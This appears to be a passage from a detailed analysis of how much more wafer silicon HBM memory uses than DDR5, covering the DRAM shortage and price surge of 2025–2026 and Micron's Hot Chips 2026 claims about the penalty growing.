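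The footprint probably grew, since SK hynix's own slides and TrendForce both describe HBM4 as larger. But *SK hynix shows 16-Hi HBM4 memory for AI accelerators*, a trade-show report from Tom's Hardware, gives both generations the same outline of about 10.5 by 12 millimetres. If so, SK hynix fitted the additional wiring into the old area, and the die-area ratio might not have changed.

### Who makes the base die

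The trade ratio also depends on which factory makes the base die. HBM3E base dies still came from DRAM wafers, but SK hynix's and Samsung's HBM4 base dies do not. TSMC, a chip foundry, makes SK hynix's on a 12-nanometre logic process, and Samsung's foundry business makes its own on a more advanced 4-nanometre process, according to Ahmad and colleagues.

Making the base die of a 12-high stack in a logic factory instead of on DRAM wafers lowers the trade ratio by about 8%. That would offset roughly half of the growth in the footprint, reducing the estimate from 3.4 to 3.5 down to 3.1 to 3.2. The stack contains as much silicon as before, but the base die now competes with processors and other chips and does not reduce the supply of DDR5.

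Micron said in December 2025 that it designs and makes both the base die and the memory dies of its HBM4. If those base dies occupy production lines that could make memory, Micron does not get this reduction, and its ratio for HBM4 could be about 8% higher than SK hynix's even with identical memory dies and yields. In that case, a ratio that is accurate for Micron may be slightly too high for the rest of the industry.

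The difference could disappear with HBM4E. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4* describes the 3-nanometre base dies that TSMC and the chip designer GUC are preparing for that generation. Any memory maker that buys them will need DRAM wafers only for the memory dies. Customers may pay for extra functions in such a base die, but those functions would not further reduce the number of DRAM wafers needed per bit.

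### How a smaller die can have a higher ratio

A newer node can make an HBM die smaller and still raise the trade ratio. Suppose a DDR5 die measures 55 square millimetres and an HBM die of the same capacity measures 110, with the extra 55 taken up by additional banks, wiring and TSVs. A new node that fits 30% more DDR5 bits on a wafer shrinks the DDR5 die to about 42 square millimetres. If the corresponding part of the HBM die shrinks equally and the additional part doesn't shrink at all, the HBM die shrinks to about 97. It is 12% smaller, but the area ratio has risen from 2 to 2.3.

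The additional part would probably shrink somewhat, so the example overstates the effect. If it shrank from 55 to 49, the ratio would be about 2.15. The 30% is realistic, though. Micron's *1 gamma technology brief* reports a gain of more than 30% over 1-beta in bits per wafer for DDR5, and Micron expected 1-gamma to supply most of its DRAM bits in the second half of 2026. Its HBM moves to that node only with HBM4E, in 2027. Until then, comparing Micron's HBM4 with its newest DDR5 gives a higher ratio than a same-node comparison would.

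Samsung moved its HBM ahead two nodes, from 1a for HBM3E to 1c for HBM4, but a 12-high stack still holds 36 gigabytes. By comparison, its LPDDR5X gained 31% in density from 1a to 1b alone. Jung, Min and Kim (2026) make the same point about HBM stack capacity over these two nodes in *NOVA*, a proposal for a new kind of stacked memory. Ahmad and colleagues explain that the space freed by 1c's smaller cells went to fitting four times as many TSVs. Samsung could have used that space for more storage, as it would have in DDR5.

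The area HBM needs per bit, relative to DDR5, may not rise again with HBM4E. SK hynix made its memory dies on the 1b node through HBM4 and has switched to 1c for HBM4E, TrendForce reported in June 2026, citing the Korean newspaper ET News. The samples hold 48 gigabytes in twelve layers, according to Wccftech's *SK Hynix Samples HBM4E With 48 GB Capacity and 16 Gbps* (2026). Each die therefore holds 32 gigabits, a third more than HBM4's 24. Conventional memory gains about as much from the same change of node. Micron's DDR5 gains more than 30%, and graphics memory gains 33% if one compares a Samsung die on 1b with an SK hynix die on 1c. If the HBM dies keep the same footprint, HBM4E will need about as much area relative to DDR5 as HBM4 does. For the ratio to rise as Micron expects, the dies would have to grow again, perhaps to support the 16 gigabits per second per pin that SK hynix promises,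 or more of them would have to fail.

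## From late 2025: HBM's part in the memory shortage and the price rises

DRAM was still getting cheaper at the start of 2025. The industry's revenue fell 5.5% in the first quarter, to $27 billion, because contract prices for conventional DRAM dropped and makers shipped less HBM, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. (A contract price is the price that large buyers agree with memory makers, usually each quarter.) By October, cloud companies were ordering so much server memory that TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) raised the expected price increase for the fourth quarter from 8–13% to 18–23%. Conventional DRAM prices rose 45–50% that quarter, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026).

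When Micron reported its results on 17 December 2025, Mehrotra said industry supply would stay substantially short of demand "for the foreseeable future". He attributed this partly to customers' plans for AI data centres, which had sharply raised their forecasts of their memory and storage needs. He said a "dramatic increase" in demand for HBM was straining supply further because of its 3-to-1 trade ratio with DDR5. Makers also needed more cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor where they process wafers, and cleanrooms were taking longer to build. Micron expected supply to stay tight beyond 2026.

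Mehrotra said Micron was "disappointed to be unable to meet demand from our customers" in every market it served. He said it could supply only 50% to 66% of what its core customers wanted, according to the Korean news site iNews24, cited in TrendForce's *Micron Hikes CapEx to $20B with 2026 HBM Supply Fully Booked* (2025). Buyers tend to order more than they need when memory is scarce, so the real shortfall was probably smaller. Micron's results showed that phone and PC makers were already going short. In the quarter to November, its phone and PC division shipped fewer bits than in the quarter before but earned 13% more revenue.

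### How HBM displaces other memory

Suppose the industry devotes a share *h* of its DRAM wafers to HBM at a trade ratio of *r*. Compared with an industry that makes only DDR5, its total output of bits is:

total bits = (1 − h) + h/r

If HBM takes 20% of wafers (*h*) and uses three times as much silicon per bit as conventional DRAM (*r* = 3), total bit output is 0.80 + 0.067 = 0.867 of what the same wafers would produce without HBM. The industry makes 13% fewer bits, and buyers of conventional DRAM get 20% fewer.

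Only part of that 20% comes from the silicon penalty. If HBM took no more silicon than DDR5, the same HBM bits would need 6.7 of every 100 wafers. So of the 20 wafers that conventional DRAM loses, 6.7 go to the additional bits that AI customers want, and 13.3 go to the penalty.

If *r* rises to 4 and customers buy the same amount of HBM, HBM needs 26.7 wafers instead of 20, and conventional output drops from 80 to 73.3, or by 8%. The published sizes of HBM4 suggest a smaller rise. At a ratio of 3.4, HBM would need 22.7 wafers and conventional output would drop by about 3%, but only once HBM4 had completely replaced HBM3E.

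### How many wafers HBM takes

Published estimates of HBM's share of wafers are few and differ in what they count. TrendForce expected the newest nodes to make up about 40% of all DRAM wafers at the end of 2024. HBM's 35% share of wafers on those nodes is therefore about 14% of the total, which matches Wu's estimate.

AI will consume nearly 20% of the world's DRAM capacity in 2026, according to an estimate from Taiwan's *Commercial Times* that TrendForce reported in December 2025. The estimate counts each gigabyte of HBM as four gigabytes of standard DRAM and each gigabyte of GDDR7 as 1.7. Because the total includes GDDR7, HBM's own share is a little lower. It would be at most about 15% if each gigabyte of HBM counted as three gigabytes instead of four.

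Memory makers differ widely in how much of their DRAM production they give to HBM. Naji and Bilbao wrote in January 2026 that SK hynix was giving more than half of its DRAM wafers to HBM. Borecraft's blog post *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends* cites the Korean outlet The Bell, which put HBM at nearly 30% of SK hynix's DRAM output. Both figures could be right if The Bell was counting bits. If HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, 30% of the bits would take 56% of the wafers.

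The share of Micron's DRAM wafers used for HBM can be estimated from its revenue. In the summer of 2025 it sold nearly $2 billion of HBM out of $9.0 billion of DRAM, or 22%, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). If HBM sells for three times as much per bit as other DRAM and takes three times the silicon, its share of wafers is also 22%. If it sells for five times as much but still takes three times the silicon, its share of wafers is about 15%.

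SK hynix's figure also gives a rough estimate of HBM's share of all DRAM wafers. The company earns about a quarter of DRAM revenue and has 50–60% of the HBM market. If it processes a quarter of the world's DRAM wafers and half of them become HBM, its HBM takes 12.5% of all wafers, and HBM from all makers takes 21–25%. The true figure may be lower, because SK hynix sells so much expensive HBM that its share of wafers is probably smaller than its share of revenue.

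| Estimate | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | Trade ratio | Bits lost compared with all DDR5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, whole industry, end of 2024 | 14% | 3 | 9% |
| Micron alone, summer 2025 | 15–22% | 3 | 10–15% |
| *Commercial Times*, whole industry, 2026 | nearly 20%, including GDDR7 | 4 | up to 15% |
| SK hynix alone, early 2026 | over 50% | 3 | over 33% |
| Whole industry, scaled up from SK hynix | 21–25% | 3 | 14–17% |

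A fifth of all wafers is a reasonable figure for HBM's share in 2026, and that is a large part of the industry's capacity. But a shortage that began in late 2025 has to come from something that changed around then. If HBM's share rose from 14% at the end of 2024 to 20% in 2026, conventional DRAM's share fell from 86% to 80%, a relative loss of 7%. Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more DRAM bits in 2026 than in 2025. At that rate, makers would replace the lost conventional DRAM output in about five months.

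### Whether HBM caused the price rises

A small shortfall can raise memory prices a lot, because nobody can build a phone or a server without memory. If a 10% higher price makes buyers want only 2% less memory, losing 7% of supply raises the price by about 44%. If they want only 1% less, the price doubles. These sensitivities are invented. Actual contract prices rose about sixfold between the third quarter of 2025 and the end of 2026, and some of the extra wafers had shifted to HBM before that period began. HBM's growth could explain a noticeable part of such a rise and still leave most of it unexplained.

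The timing also suggests that HBM wasn't the only cause of the price rises. HBM was already taking about 14% of wafers when conventional DRAM prices fell in early 2025. By mid-December Micron had agreed the price and volume of all the HBM it would make in 2026, so at Micron, at least, the number of wafers needed for HBM that year was largely settled. Yet on 2 February 2026 TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised the forecast price rise for the first quarter from 55–60% to 90–95%. TrendForce explained that PC makers had shipped more machines than expected in late 2025 and were running down their stocks, and that cloud companies and server makers were competing hard for annual supply contracts.

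Server demand is the best-supported of the other causes. Evertiq, citing TrendForce, reported that cloud companies began buying general-purpose servers as well as AI servers as use of AI shifted from training models to running them. These machines need RDIMMs, the DDR5 modules made for servers, in many sizes. Micron had seen the same change in September 2025, when it raised its growth forecast for traditional servers from zero to a mid-single-digit percentage. It attributed this partly to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user and start ordinary server jobs along the way. In three months, it raised its 2025 growth forecast for all servers from 10% to the high teens.

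The cloud companies could also pay more than anyone else. According to DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price-tracking service, they accepted higher prices to secure supply, and other customers then had to follow. In *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026), TrendForce forecast that the big cloud companies' capital spending would rise 98% in 2026 and that DRAM and flash storage would take 47% of it. Vivek Arya of Bank of America put memory's share of spending on AI infrastructure at 35%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff*.

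Supply had been weak since the slump of 2023, when Micron and other makers cut production. Samsung widened its cuts late in the third quarter of that year, mainly in DDR4, TechPowerUp reported. *Memory Summary for Q4 2023*, a post on an investors' forum, described the industry's cuts as deep and its spending on equipment as muted. The post forecast that supply would grow by a low-to-mid single-digit percentage in 2024, while demand would grow by a mid-teens percentage. Since a new factory takes years to build, a maker that limited its investment in 2023 and 2024 had fewer wafers to sell in 2026.

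Makers had reason to be cautious. In October 2024 Jim Handy, an analyst at Objective Analysis, warned that purchases for AI data centres were propping up the market and that oversupply and a price correction would follow (Blocks and Files, *Analyst warns of memory oversupply from AI server demand*, 2024). For a few months in early 2025 he seemed to be right. Starting a large factory in 2024 to meet AI demand would have looked reckless that spring, though by spring 2026 it would have looked very shrewd.

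When orders surged, the existing cleanrooms had little room for more machines. According to Borecraft, citing TrendForce, the three big makers put most of their 2026 capital spending into equipment for HBM4, hybrid bonding and the move to new nodes, leaving little for additional wafers. HBM therefore competes with conventional DRAM for wafers and also for money and floor space, which the displacement formula leaves out.

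Without more wafers, memory makers depend on new nodes to increase supply. If a node fits 30% more bits on a wafer, as Micron's 1-gamma does for DDR5, and takes two years to spread through the factories, supply grows by 14% a year. If demand grew by 20% a year, it would be about 10% ahead of supply after two years, a bigger gap than the 7% from HBM's additional wafers. Continued production of older memory also slowed the move to new nodes. Micron said in September 2025 that the industry was still making DDR4 and LPDDR4 for customers who needed them, and that this would limit supply growth in 2026.

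Buyers made the shortage worse by buying ahead. TrendForce expected server customers to build up stocks of RDIMMs in the second half of 2026, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). PC makers kept buying in the fourth quarter, even as higher laptop prices hurt their sales, because they expected less memory to be available in 2027, according to 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, a report for the Taiwanese site Newtalk. Stockpiling adds to demand, which then drops when buyers stop, so it could also make a later fall in prices steeper.

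### How analysts divide the blame

Commentators who call HBM the main cause mostly point to the silicon penalty. Tom's Hardware goes too far in writing that the growing penalty "is the reason why PC memory hit record prices this year". Even if the ratio had risen from 3 to 3.4 in a single year, it would have cut conventional DRAM output by about 3%. DQIndia's *HBM has broken the memory cycle* argues more broadly that makers have moved wafers, cleanrooms and packaging to a product that behaves differently from ordinary memory, so the usual cycle of shortage and glut no longer applies. This argument fits SK hynix, which puts over half its wafers into HBM, much better than Micron.

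Others attribute the shortage partly to HBM. TechInsights (2026) names both HBM's threefold wafer use and demand from data centres, and expects the shortage to last until late in the decade. Naji and Bilbao blame the makers' focus on HBM for tight capacity in traditional DRAM, but add that AI clusters also need conventional memory for their central processors, network cards and storage controllers. IDC (2026), a market research firm, stressed in June that server demand was growing faster than supply could respond.

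Bashir (2026) called the shortage "a strategically managed scarcity" in which makers deliberately supply too little because it is profitable. Some evidence supports this. Micron promised investors "supply discipline" in September 2025, and TrendForce described disciplined production cuts in July 2026 in the older DRAM used in televisions and set-top boxes. But Micron also raised its planned capital spending for fiscal 2026 from $18 billion to $20 billion in December and to $27 billion by June. A company trying to keep memory scarce would be unlikely to do that, although it could still choose which customers go short.

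By then, makers also had less reason to use wafers for HBM. In October 2025 TrendForce expected DDR5 to become more profitable than HBM3E in 2026. If AI companies had bought the same amount of HBM but no additional conventional memory, prices would probably have risen much less. AI caused most of the shortage, but its demand for ordinary server memory seems to have raised prices more than its demand for HBM did.

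### Contract prices by quarter

The table gives TrendForce's figures for conventional DRAM. The price level is calculated from the middle of each range, starting from 100 in the third quarter of 2025.

| Quarter | Change from previous quarter | Price level |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | 148 |
| Q1 2026 | +93–98% | 288 |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% | 463 |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% | 535 |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | +10–15% | 601 |
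| Q1 2027 (forecast) | +5–10% | 646 |
| Q2 2027 (forecast) | +3–8% | 682 |
| Q3 2027 (forecast) | 0–5% | 699 |
| Q4 2027 (forecast) | 0–5% | 717 |

The widely quoted price increase of 90–95% for the first quarter of 2026 was TrendForce's February forecast. The actual increase was slightly higher, at 93–98%, according to GMT8 Press' *TrendForce*, a summary of the firm's later revenue survey. PC memory prices were expected to more than double in that quarter, and server and phone memory prices to rise by about 90%, all record increases. The figures for the second and third quarters are TrendForce's forecasts from around the start of each quarter, published in DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) and in the July survey. The 2027 figures come from a presentation in Seoul on 18 November, reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth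 Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

Revenue provides a check on the price series. The industry's DRAM revenue rose from $53.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a 3.6-fold increase that matches the rise in the table's price level. The match is partly luck, since revenue includes HBM and makers also shipped more bits, but it confirms that most of the increase in revenue came from higher prices.

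Prices rose by a smaller percentage in the third quarter of 2026 (13–18%) than when the shortage began in late 2025 (45–50%), but PC makers faced a larger increase in dollars per gigabyte because the later rise started from a much higher price. It added about 72 points to the price level, compared with 48 for the earlier rise.

### Why the rise slowed

TrendForce said in July that makers of PCs and phones had reached the limit of what they could pay. It also said percentage increases would be smaller because prices were already high and long-term contracts were becoming more common. According to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26*, phone brands accepted suppliers' quotes "almost unconditionally" in the first half of 2026 but then began to resist. TrendForce expected phone memory prices to rise only 8–13% in the third quarter. By the fourth quarter, long-term contracts capped the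 price of nearly half of all purchases, according to Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026), a Chinese report on TrendForce's findings of 1 December.

Better supply had little to do with the slowdown in price growth. In *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, an article for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, Han (2026) reported that shortages were getting worse while price growth slowed. Han's industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. That forecast can hardly apply to total output, because TrendForce reported on 1 December that makers were still shipping more bits as they expanded capacity and moved to newer nodes. Han's sources may have meant the memory left for buyers without long-term contracts.

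In the autumn, some of the demand began to look less certain. Some Chinese cloud companies cut their 2027 orders for server DRAM outside their long-term contracts, though North American companies quickly took up the memory, according to *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026), a Korean report on TrendForce's forecasts. Companies in the supply chain were also reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028, and their buying slowed slightly. Yicai's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) lists TrendForce's reasons, none of which concerns the amount of silicon that HBM needs: possible changes in American policy that could delay data centres, possible changes in how Nvidia finances smaller cloud companies, and uncertainty over where advanced chips may go.

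TrendForce expected contract prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028. The research firm Counterpoint expected them to stabilise around the middle of 2027. *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) pointed out that memory makers predicted a longer shortage. In June, Micron could not say when supply would catch up. The makers benefit when customers believe the shortage will last. But TrendForce had greatly underestimated the earlier price rises. It initially forecast increases of 8–13% for the fourth quarter of 2025 and 55–60% for the following quarter, but the actual increases were 45–50% and 93–98%.

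### What it did to PCs and phones

In August 2026 an ordinary 32-gigabyte kit of DDR5 for a desktop PC cost about $392, up from $110 to $140 a year earlier, Tom's Hardware reported. A 128-gigabyte set cost more than $3,399, over twice as much per gigabyte. *RAM Prices in 2027* (Pritchard, 2026) gives an average American price for a 32-gigabyte kit of about $675 by late November, and still rising. The August and November prices may cover different products, so the increase between them is uncertain. If they are comparable, shop prices in the summer were roughly three times their old level, while contract prices were roughly five times theirs, and shop prices had mostly caught up by November.

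HP told investors in February that DRAM made up 35% of the cost of building a PC, up from 15–18% a quarter earlier. If the other parts cost the same as before, HP was paying 2.5 to 3 times as much for memory, and the whole PC cost 26–31% more to build. This fits the contract prices, which rose 45–50% and then doubled, to about three times their starting level. The research firm Gartner expected PC shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026.

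Laptop buyers felt the increase later, because manufacturers first used up parts they had bought at lower prices. TrendForce expected retail laptop prices to rise across the board in the third quarter as machines with the costlier memory reached shops.

Makers of cheap phones were the least able to absorb the cost. The price of LPDDR4X, an older phone memory still common in cheap models, rose by at least 70–75% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026). Phone makers can raise prices, fit less memory or drop a model, but on a $150 phone, raising the price or cutting memory soon drives buyers away.

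By October, phone makers had used up the memory they had bought at lower prices, and smartphone production kept shrinking as the cost of new memory rose, according to 蘇's report on TrendForce's research. Phone makers therefore wanted less memory in total, but the supply allocated to them stayed tight because memory makers kept moving capacity to servers.

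## August 2026: what Micron said at Hot Chips about silicon

Mehrotra and Bhatia had forecast a rising trade ratio to investors, and Sreeramaneni made the same forecast to chip engineers in the first talk of the memory session at Hot Chips on 23 August 2026. He spent most of the talk introducing HBM's history, packaging, reliability and heat output. Rißka thought it the least spectacular talk of the session because Micron gave hardly any hints about HBM4E or HBM5. One chart extended to HBM5, but ServeTheHome noticed that its vertical axis had no labels.

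### The slide, the answer and the headlines

The threefold figure comes from a slide comparing HBM3E with DDR5, and Mehrotra had already given it for the same generation in March 2024. By August 2026 Micron had been shipping HBM4 for five months, but neither ServeTheHome nor Tom's Hardware reports a figure for HBM4.

Asked about newer parts, Sreeramaneni said the gap is "definitely not getting better", which would be true even if the ratio stayed at three. Tom's Hardware went further in its headline, describing the penalty as "widening with every generation". Its article paraphrases him as saying that the gap grows as pin speeds, bank counts, stack heights and die sizes increase. The Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社) paraphrased him in much the same way in *美光研究员警告：内存墙依然存在 HBM无法跟上计算速度的提升* (2026). He very probably did say that the gap grows, but neither outlet quoted him saying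 so.

ServeTheHome, which covered the talk slide by slide, and TrendForce's *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens* (2026), a round-up of press reports, both give the threefold figure but don't mention that it is growing. The Korean report *마이크론 "AI 성능 병목은 메모리⋯연산 속도 못 따라가는 HBM* (황, 2026) covers bandwidth, reliability and heat but doesn't mention wafers. None of the three gives a figure for HBM4.

Sreeramaneni reportedly gave taller stacks as one reason for the silicon penalty, but they raise the silicon per gigabyte only if more of them fail. According to Tom's Hardware, he said Micron can't eliminate the penalty without giving up performance, which it won't do. A slower HBM with a lower trade ratio is therefore possible in principle.

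### Micron's other statements in 2026

Otto reported that Bhatia said "more than three times" in May, a slightly stronger claim than the slide's, and that the ratio increases with each generation. *Memory의 구조적 타이트 2026년을 한참 넘어간다* (2026), an anonymous set of Korean investor notes on the same conference, lists those generations as HBM3, HBM4 and HBM4E.

Neither account ties "more than three" to a particular generation. Micron was selling both HBM3E and HBM4 at the time, so Bhatia may have meant an average. For example, if the ratio is 3 for HBM3E and 3.4 for HBM4, an even mix averages 3.2. Reading his figure as an average makes it compatible with Sreeramaneni's slide, and HBM4's ratio could still be anything from just above 3 to about 4.

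Futurum Research's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* (2026), an analysis written partly with AI, reports that in June Micron's managers gave two reasons to expect a higher cost per bit, higher trade ratios and new factories. The managers were talking about both HBM and low-power DRAM, a type of memory originally meant for phones that Micron now also sells for servers. So HBM may not be the only AI product that takes more wafers per bit than DDR5, though Futurum gives no figure for either HBM or low-power DRAM.

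Bhatia described two changes for HBM4E that complicate his forecast. TSMC will make the base dies for the standard and custom versions, and the memory dies will move from the 1-beta node to 1-gamma, according to TrendForce's *Micron More Upbeat on Outlook, Reportedly Sets 2027 HBM4E Ramp with TSMC* (2026). If Micron's ratio includes the base die, which Micron makes itself for HBM4, the ratio would rise only if the memory dies grew by more than 8% relative to DDR5 or yields fell by a similar amount.

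The change of node affects how much DDR5 Micron gives up for each bit of HBM. Its newest DDR5 is a node ahead of its HBM4 and gets 30% more bits from a wafer, so a same-node ratio of 3.4 is effectively 3.4 × 1.3 = 4.4. This mismatch disappears once HBM4E is on 1-gamma too. Even if the same-node ratio rose to 3.8, Micron would then give up less DDR5 for each bit of HBM than it does now. The burden on Micron's factories could therefore ease for a while in 2027 even if Bhatia and Sreeramaneni are right about the trade ratio.

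### Eight times the silicon of the processors

To show how much memory surrounds a modern processor, Sreeramaneni used a package with two GPUs and eight 12-high stacks of HBM4. Each GPU was about the largest chip a lithography machine can print in one exposure. According to Fireside Alpha, he said the memory had eight times as much silicon as the GPUs and made up 90% of the total. ServeTheHome gives an area of over 12,000 square millimetres.

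The figures can be checked by counting dies. Each stack has twelve memory dies and a base die, so eight stacks have 104. Assume that each measures 120 square millimetres:

memory: 104 × 120 = 12,480 mm²

two GPUs at the exposure limit of 26 × 33 mm: 2 × 858 = 1,716 mm²

ratio: 12,480 ÷ 1,716 = 7.3

memory's share: 12,480 ÷ (12,480 + 1,716) = 88%

This is a little lower than what Sreeramaneni said. A ratio of eight would require either smaller GPUs, at about 780 square millimetres each, or larger memory dies, at about 132.

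The trade ratio depends on which of the two figures is right. Micron's HBM3E stack has a footprint of 121 square millimetres, and its HBM4 dies hold the same 24 gigabits as its HBM3E dies. If the HBM4 dies measure about 120 square millimetres, Micron has fitted the additional banks and wiring into roughly the old area, but if they measure 132, they have grown by at least 9%. An area of "over 12,000" fits both cases, though a speaker with a total of 13,700 would probably have given a higher round number. Micron's slide therefore doesn't clearly show that its HBM4 die is larger than its HBM3E die, and if anything suggests that it isn't.

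The 90% share doesn't measure the silicon penalty, because most of the imbalance comes from the amount of memory that AI models need. HBM's larger dies add the rest. The eight stacks hold 288 gigabytes, or 2,304 gigabits. At 0.435 gigabits per square millimetre, the density of Micron's 1-beta DRAM, ordinary memory dies with the same capacity would cover about 5,300 square millimetres. That is still three times the area of the GPUs and would be 76% of the silicon.

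HBM uses more silicon but saves space on the circuit board because its dies are stacked. SK hynix made this argument in its own talk, where it compared four stacks of HBM3E with twelve chips of GDDR6, an older graphics memory, and found that HBM offered more bandwidth and capacity in less space, ServeTheHome reported.

### How many wafers an accelerator needs

A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of 70,686 square millimetres, enough for 589 dies of 120 square millimetres if none were lost at the round edge. A standard correction for that loss leaves about 530. The package uses 96 memory dies, so one wafer supplies about 5.5 packages (530 ÷ 96), and a million packages need at least 180,000 wafers.

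That minimum assumes every die works. The table adds an estimate in which 67.5% of the silicon ends up in working stacks. Combined with a 90% yield for DDR5, that share reproduced Micron's ratio of three for HBM3E. The table also shows the effect of 140-square-millimetre dies, close to the larger outline SK hynix gives for its HBM4.

| Area of a memory die | Share of silicon in working stacks | Packages per wafer | Wafers for a million packages |
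|---|---|---|---|
| 120 mm² | 100% | 5.5 | 181,000 |
| 140 mm² | 100% | 4.7 | 213,000 |
| 120 mm² | 67.5% | 3.7 | 268,000 |
| 140 mm² | 67.5% | 3.2 | 316,000 |

The table leaves out the base dies, which would add about 8% to Micron's totals if they come from lines that could make memory.

Under the third row's assumptions, a factory that starts 100,000 wafers a month would need almost three months to supply a million packages. It would need less than one month, or about 90,000 wafers, to make the same total capacity of DDR5, if a 24-gigabit DDR5 die measures 55 square millimetres and 90% of the dies work. The resulting ratio of 3.0 does not independently confirm Micron's figure, because the 67.5% was chosen to fit that figure. With the larger dies, the ratio is 3.5.

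At a ratio of 3, the 288 gigabytes in one package use as much wafer area as 864 gigabytes of DDR5, enough for 27 desktop PC memory kits of 32 gigabytes each. At 3.4, the same package uses the wafer area of about 31 kits.

So far, growth in memory per processor has mattered much more than any rise in the trade ratio. HBM per GPU rose 3.6 times between Nvidia's H100 and its B300, from 80 to 288 gigabytes, Micron told investors in October, according to Quartr's *Micron Technology Investor update summary* (2026). The B300 has two processor dies and the H100 has one, so the increase per die was 1.8 times. If the ratio was 3 for both GPUs, the DDR5 displaced by each one rose from 240 to 864 gigabytes. Raising the ratio from 3 to 3.4 would add only 115 more. The HBM4 package in Sreeramaneni's example also has 288 gigabytes, so it can need more wafers than the B300 only if its trade ratio is higher.

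### Memory failures in Meta's Llama 3 training

Sreeramaneni also gave an example of what happens when so many dies depend on one another. TrendForce reported that Micron cited Meta's training of the language model Llama 3, in which HBM caused about 17% of the unexpected interruptions.

The data come from Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Over 54 days, on a cluster of up to 16,384 H100 GPUs, Meta counted 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them for maintenance, such as software updates. Of the other 419, it attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 (17.2%) to the GPUs' HBM3 memory, an average of one memory interruption every 18 hours. The GPUs worked on the model in step, so a fault in one could stop the whole job.

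Such faults were rare for a single GPU, since 72 in 16,384 GPUs over 54 days is a rate of about 3% a year. An H100 has 40 memory dies, in five stacks of eight. At the same rate of interruptions per die, a newer package with 96 dies would have a rate of about 7% a year. To keep it at 3%, each die would have to be 2.4 times as reliable. Micron could achieve part of that through stricter testing, but that would reject more dies and raise the trade ratio.

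This projection is rough. Meta counted interruptions, and an uncorrectable memory error can stop a job without permanently breaking the chip. The memory was also two generations older than HBM4, which has more wires, different base dies and newer repair circuits, so HBM4's error rate could be higher or lower. The 17% is also weak evidence of a trend, because HBM's share would have risen if Meta had fixed more of its software and network problems, even if memory failed as often as before.

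### Whether anyone else confirms the trend

SK hynix and Samsung spoke in the same session, and ServeTheHome's accounts of their talks contain no trade ratio. 财联社 wrote that Lee Jae-sik, a vice-president of SK hynix's American business, described the state of the technology in almost the same terms as Sreeramaneni. But the agreement it reports is about how closely memory makers, GPU designers, foundries and packaging companies have to cooperate on HBM, not about wafers.

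SK hynix's slides offer some support. They show a stack's footprint growing by 24–28% from an early generation, which measured 10 by 11 millimetres, to HBM4. The smaller footprint may belong to HBM2E, the oldest generation for which the talk gave a bandwidth. If so, and if its dies held 16 gigabits and were made on the 1y node, HBM2E would have stored at least 0.145 gigabits per square millimetre. SK hynix's first DDR5, also made on 1y, stored 0.21, so HBM2E would have needed at most about 1.5 times as much die area per bit.

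With the densities published for later generations, this gives a rising series: at most 1.5 for HBM2E, 1.85 for HBM3, at most 2.2 for Micron's HBM3E and at most 2.5 for SK hynix's HBM4. The series is the best outside evidence that the penalty has grown over several generations, though the steps are uncertain because the basis of comparison changes from one figure to the next. Micron's own package figures also call the last step into question.

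Samsung's talk provides less evidence. The circuits that connect a stack to the processor kept growing in area from HBM2 to HBM4, according to ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Those circuits are on the base die, which is made in a logic factory for Samsung's HBM4, so their growth no longer uses up DRAM wafers. Samsung also said that the memory dies largely determine the stack's footprint.

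The outside estimates of the ratio from 2025 and 2026 are at or above Micron's. TechInsights put it at three to four, and the *Commercial Times* put it at four. Neither estimate separates HBM3E from HBM4, so they support Micron's claim about the size of the penalty more than its claim that the penalty is growing.

### What Micron gains from the claim

Micron knows the area and yield of every die it makes, while outsiders have to infer both from package outlines and photographs. But Micron also profits when customers expect memory to stay scarce. Its revenue in the quarter to May 2026 was $41.5 billion, up from $9.3 billion a year earlier, with an adjusted operating margin of 81%, according to Futurum. By then, customers had backed multi-year supply agreements with more than $22 billion in deposits and other commitments. Buyers have good reason to sign these agreements if they believe each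 generation of HBM will leave fewer wafers for everything else.

Micron's managers use the argument this way. On a June call with analysts (Micron, 2026), Mark Murphy, the chief financial officer, listed "HBM soaking up more wafers" among the reasons the company expects strong results to last. Sumit Sadana, the chief business officer, said on the same call that Micron aims to keep its share of the HBM market in line with its share of DRAM. On Counterpoint's second-quarter figures, Micron had 24% of DRAM and at most 17% of HBM. To match the two shares in a market of the same size, it would need to sell at least 40% more HBM, which would increase the displacement it is warning about.

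Mehrotra made the forecast more than a year before the shortage, so Micron didn't invent it to justify the prices of 2026. But by August 2026 Micron had HBM4 in volume production and could have replaced the forecast with an actual figure.

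## Whether the memory wall is getting worse, as Micron said

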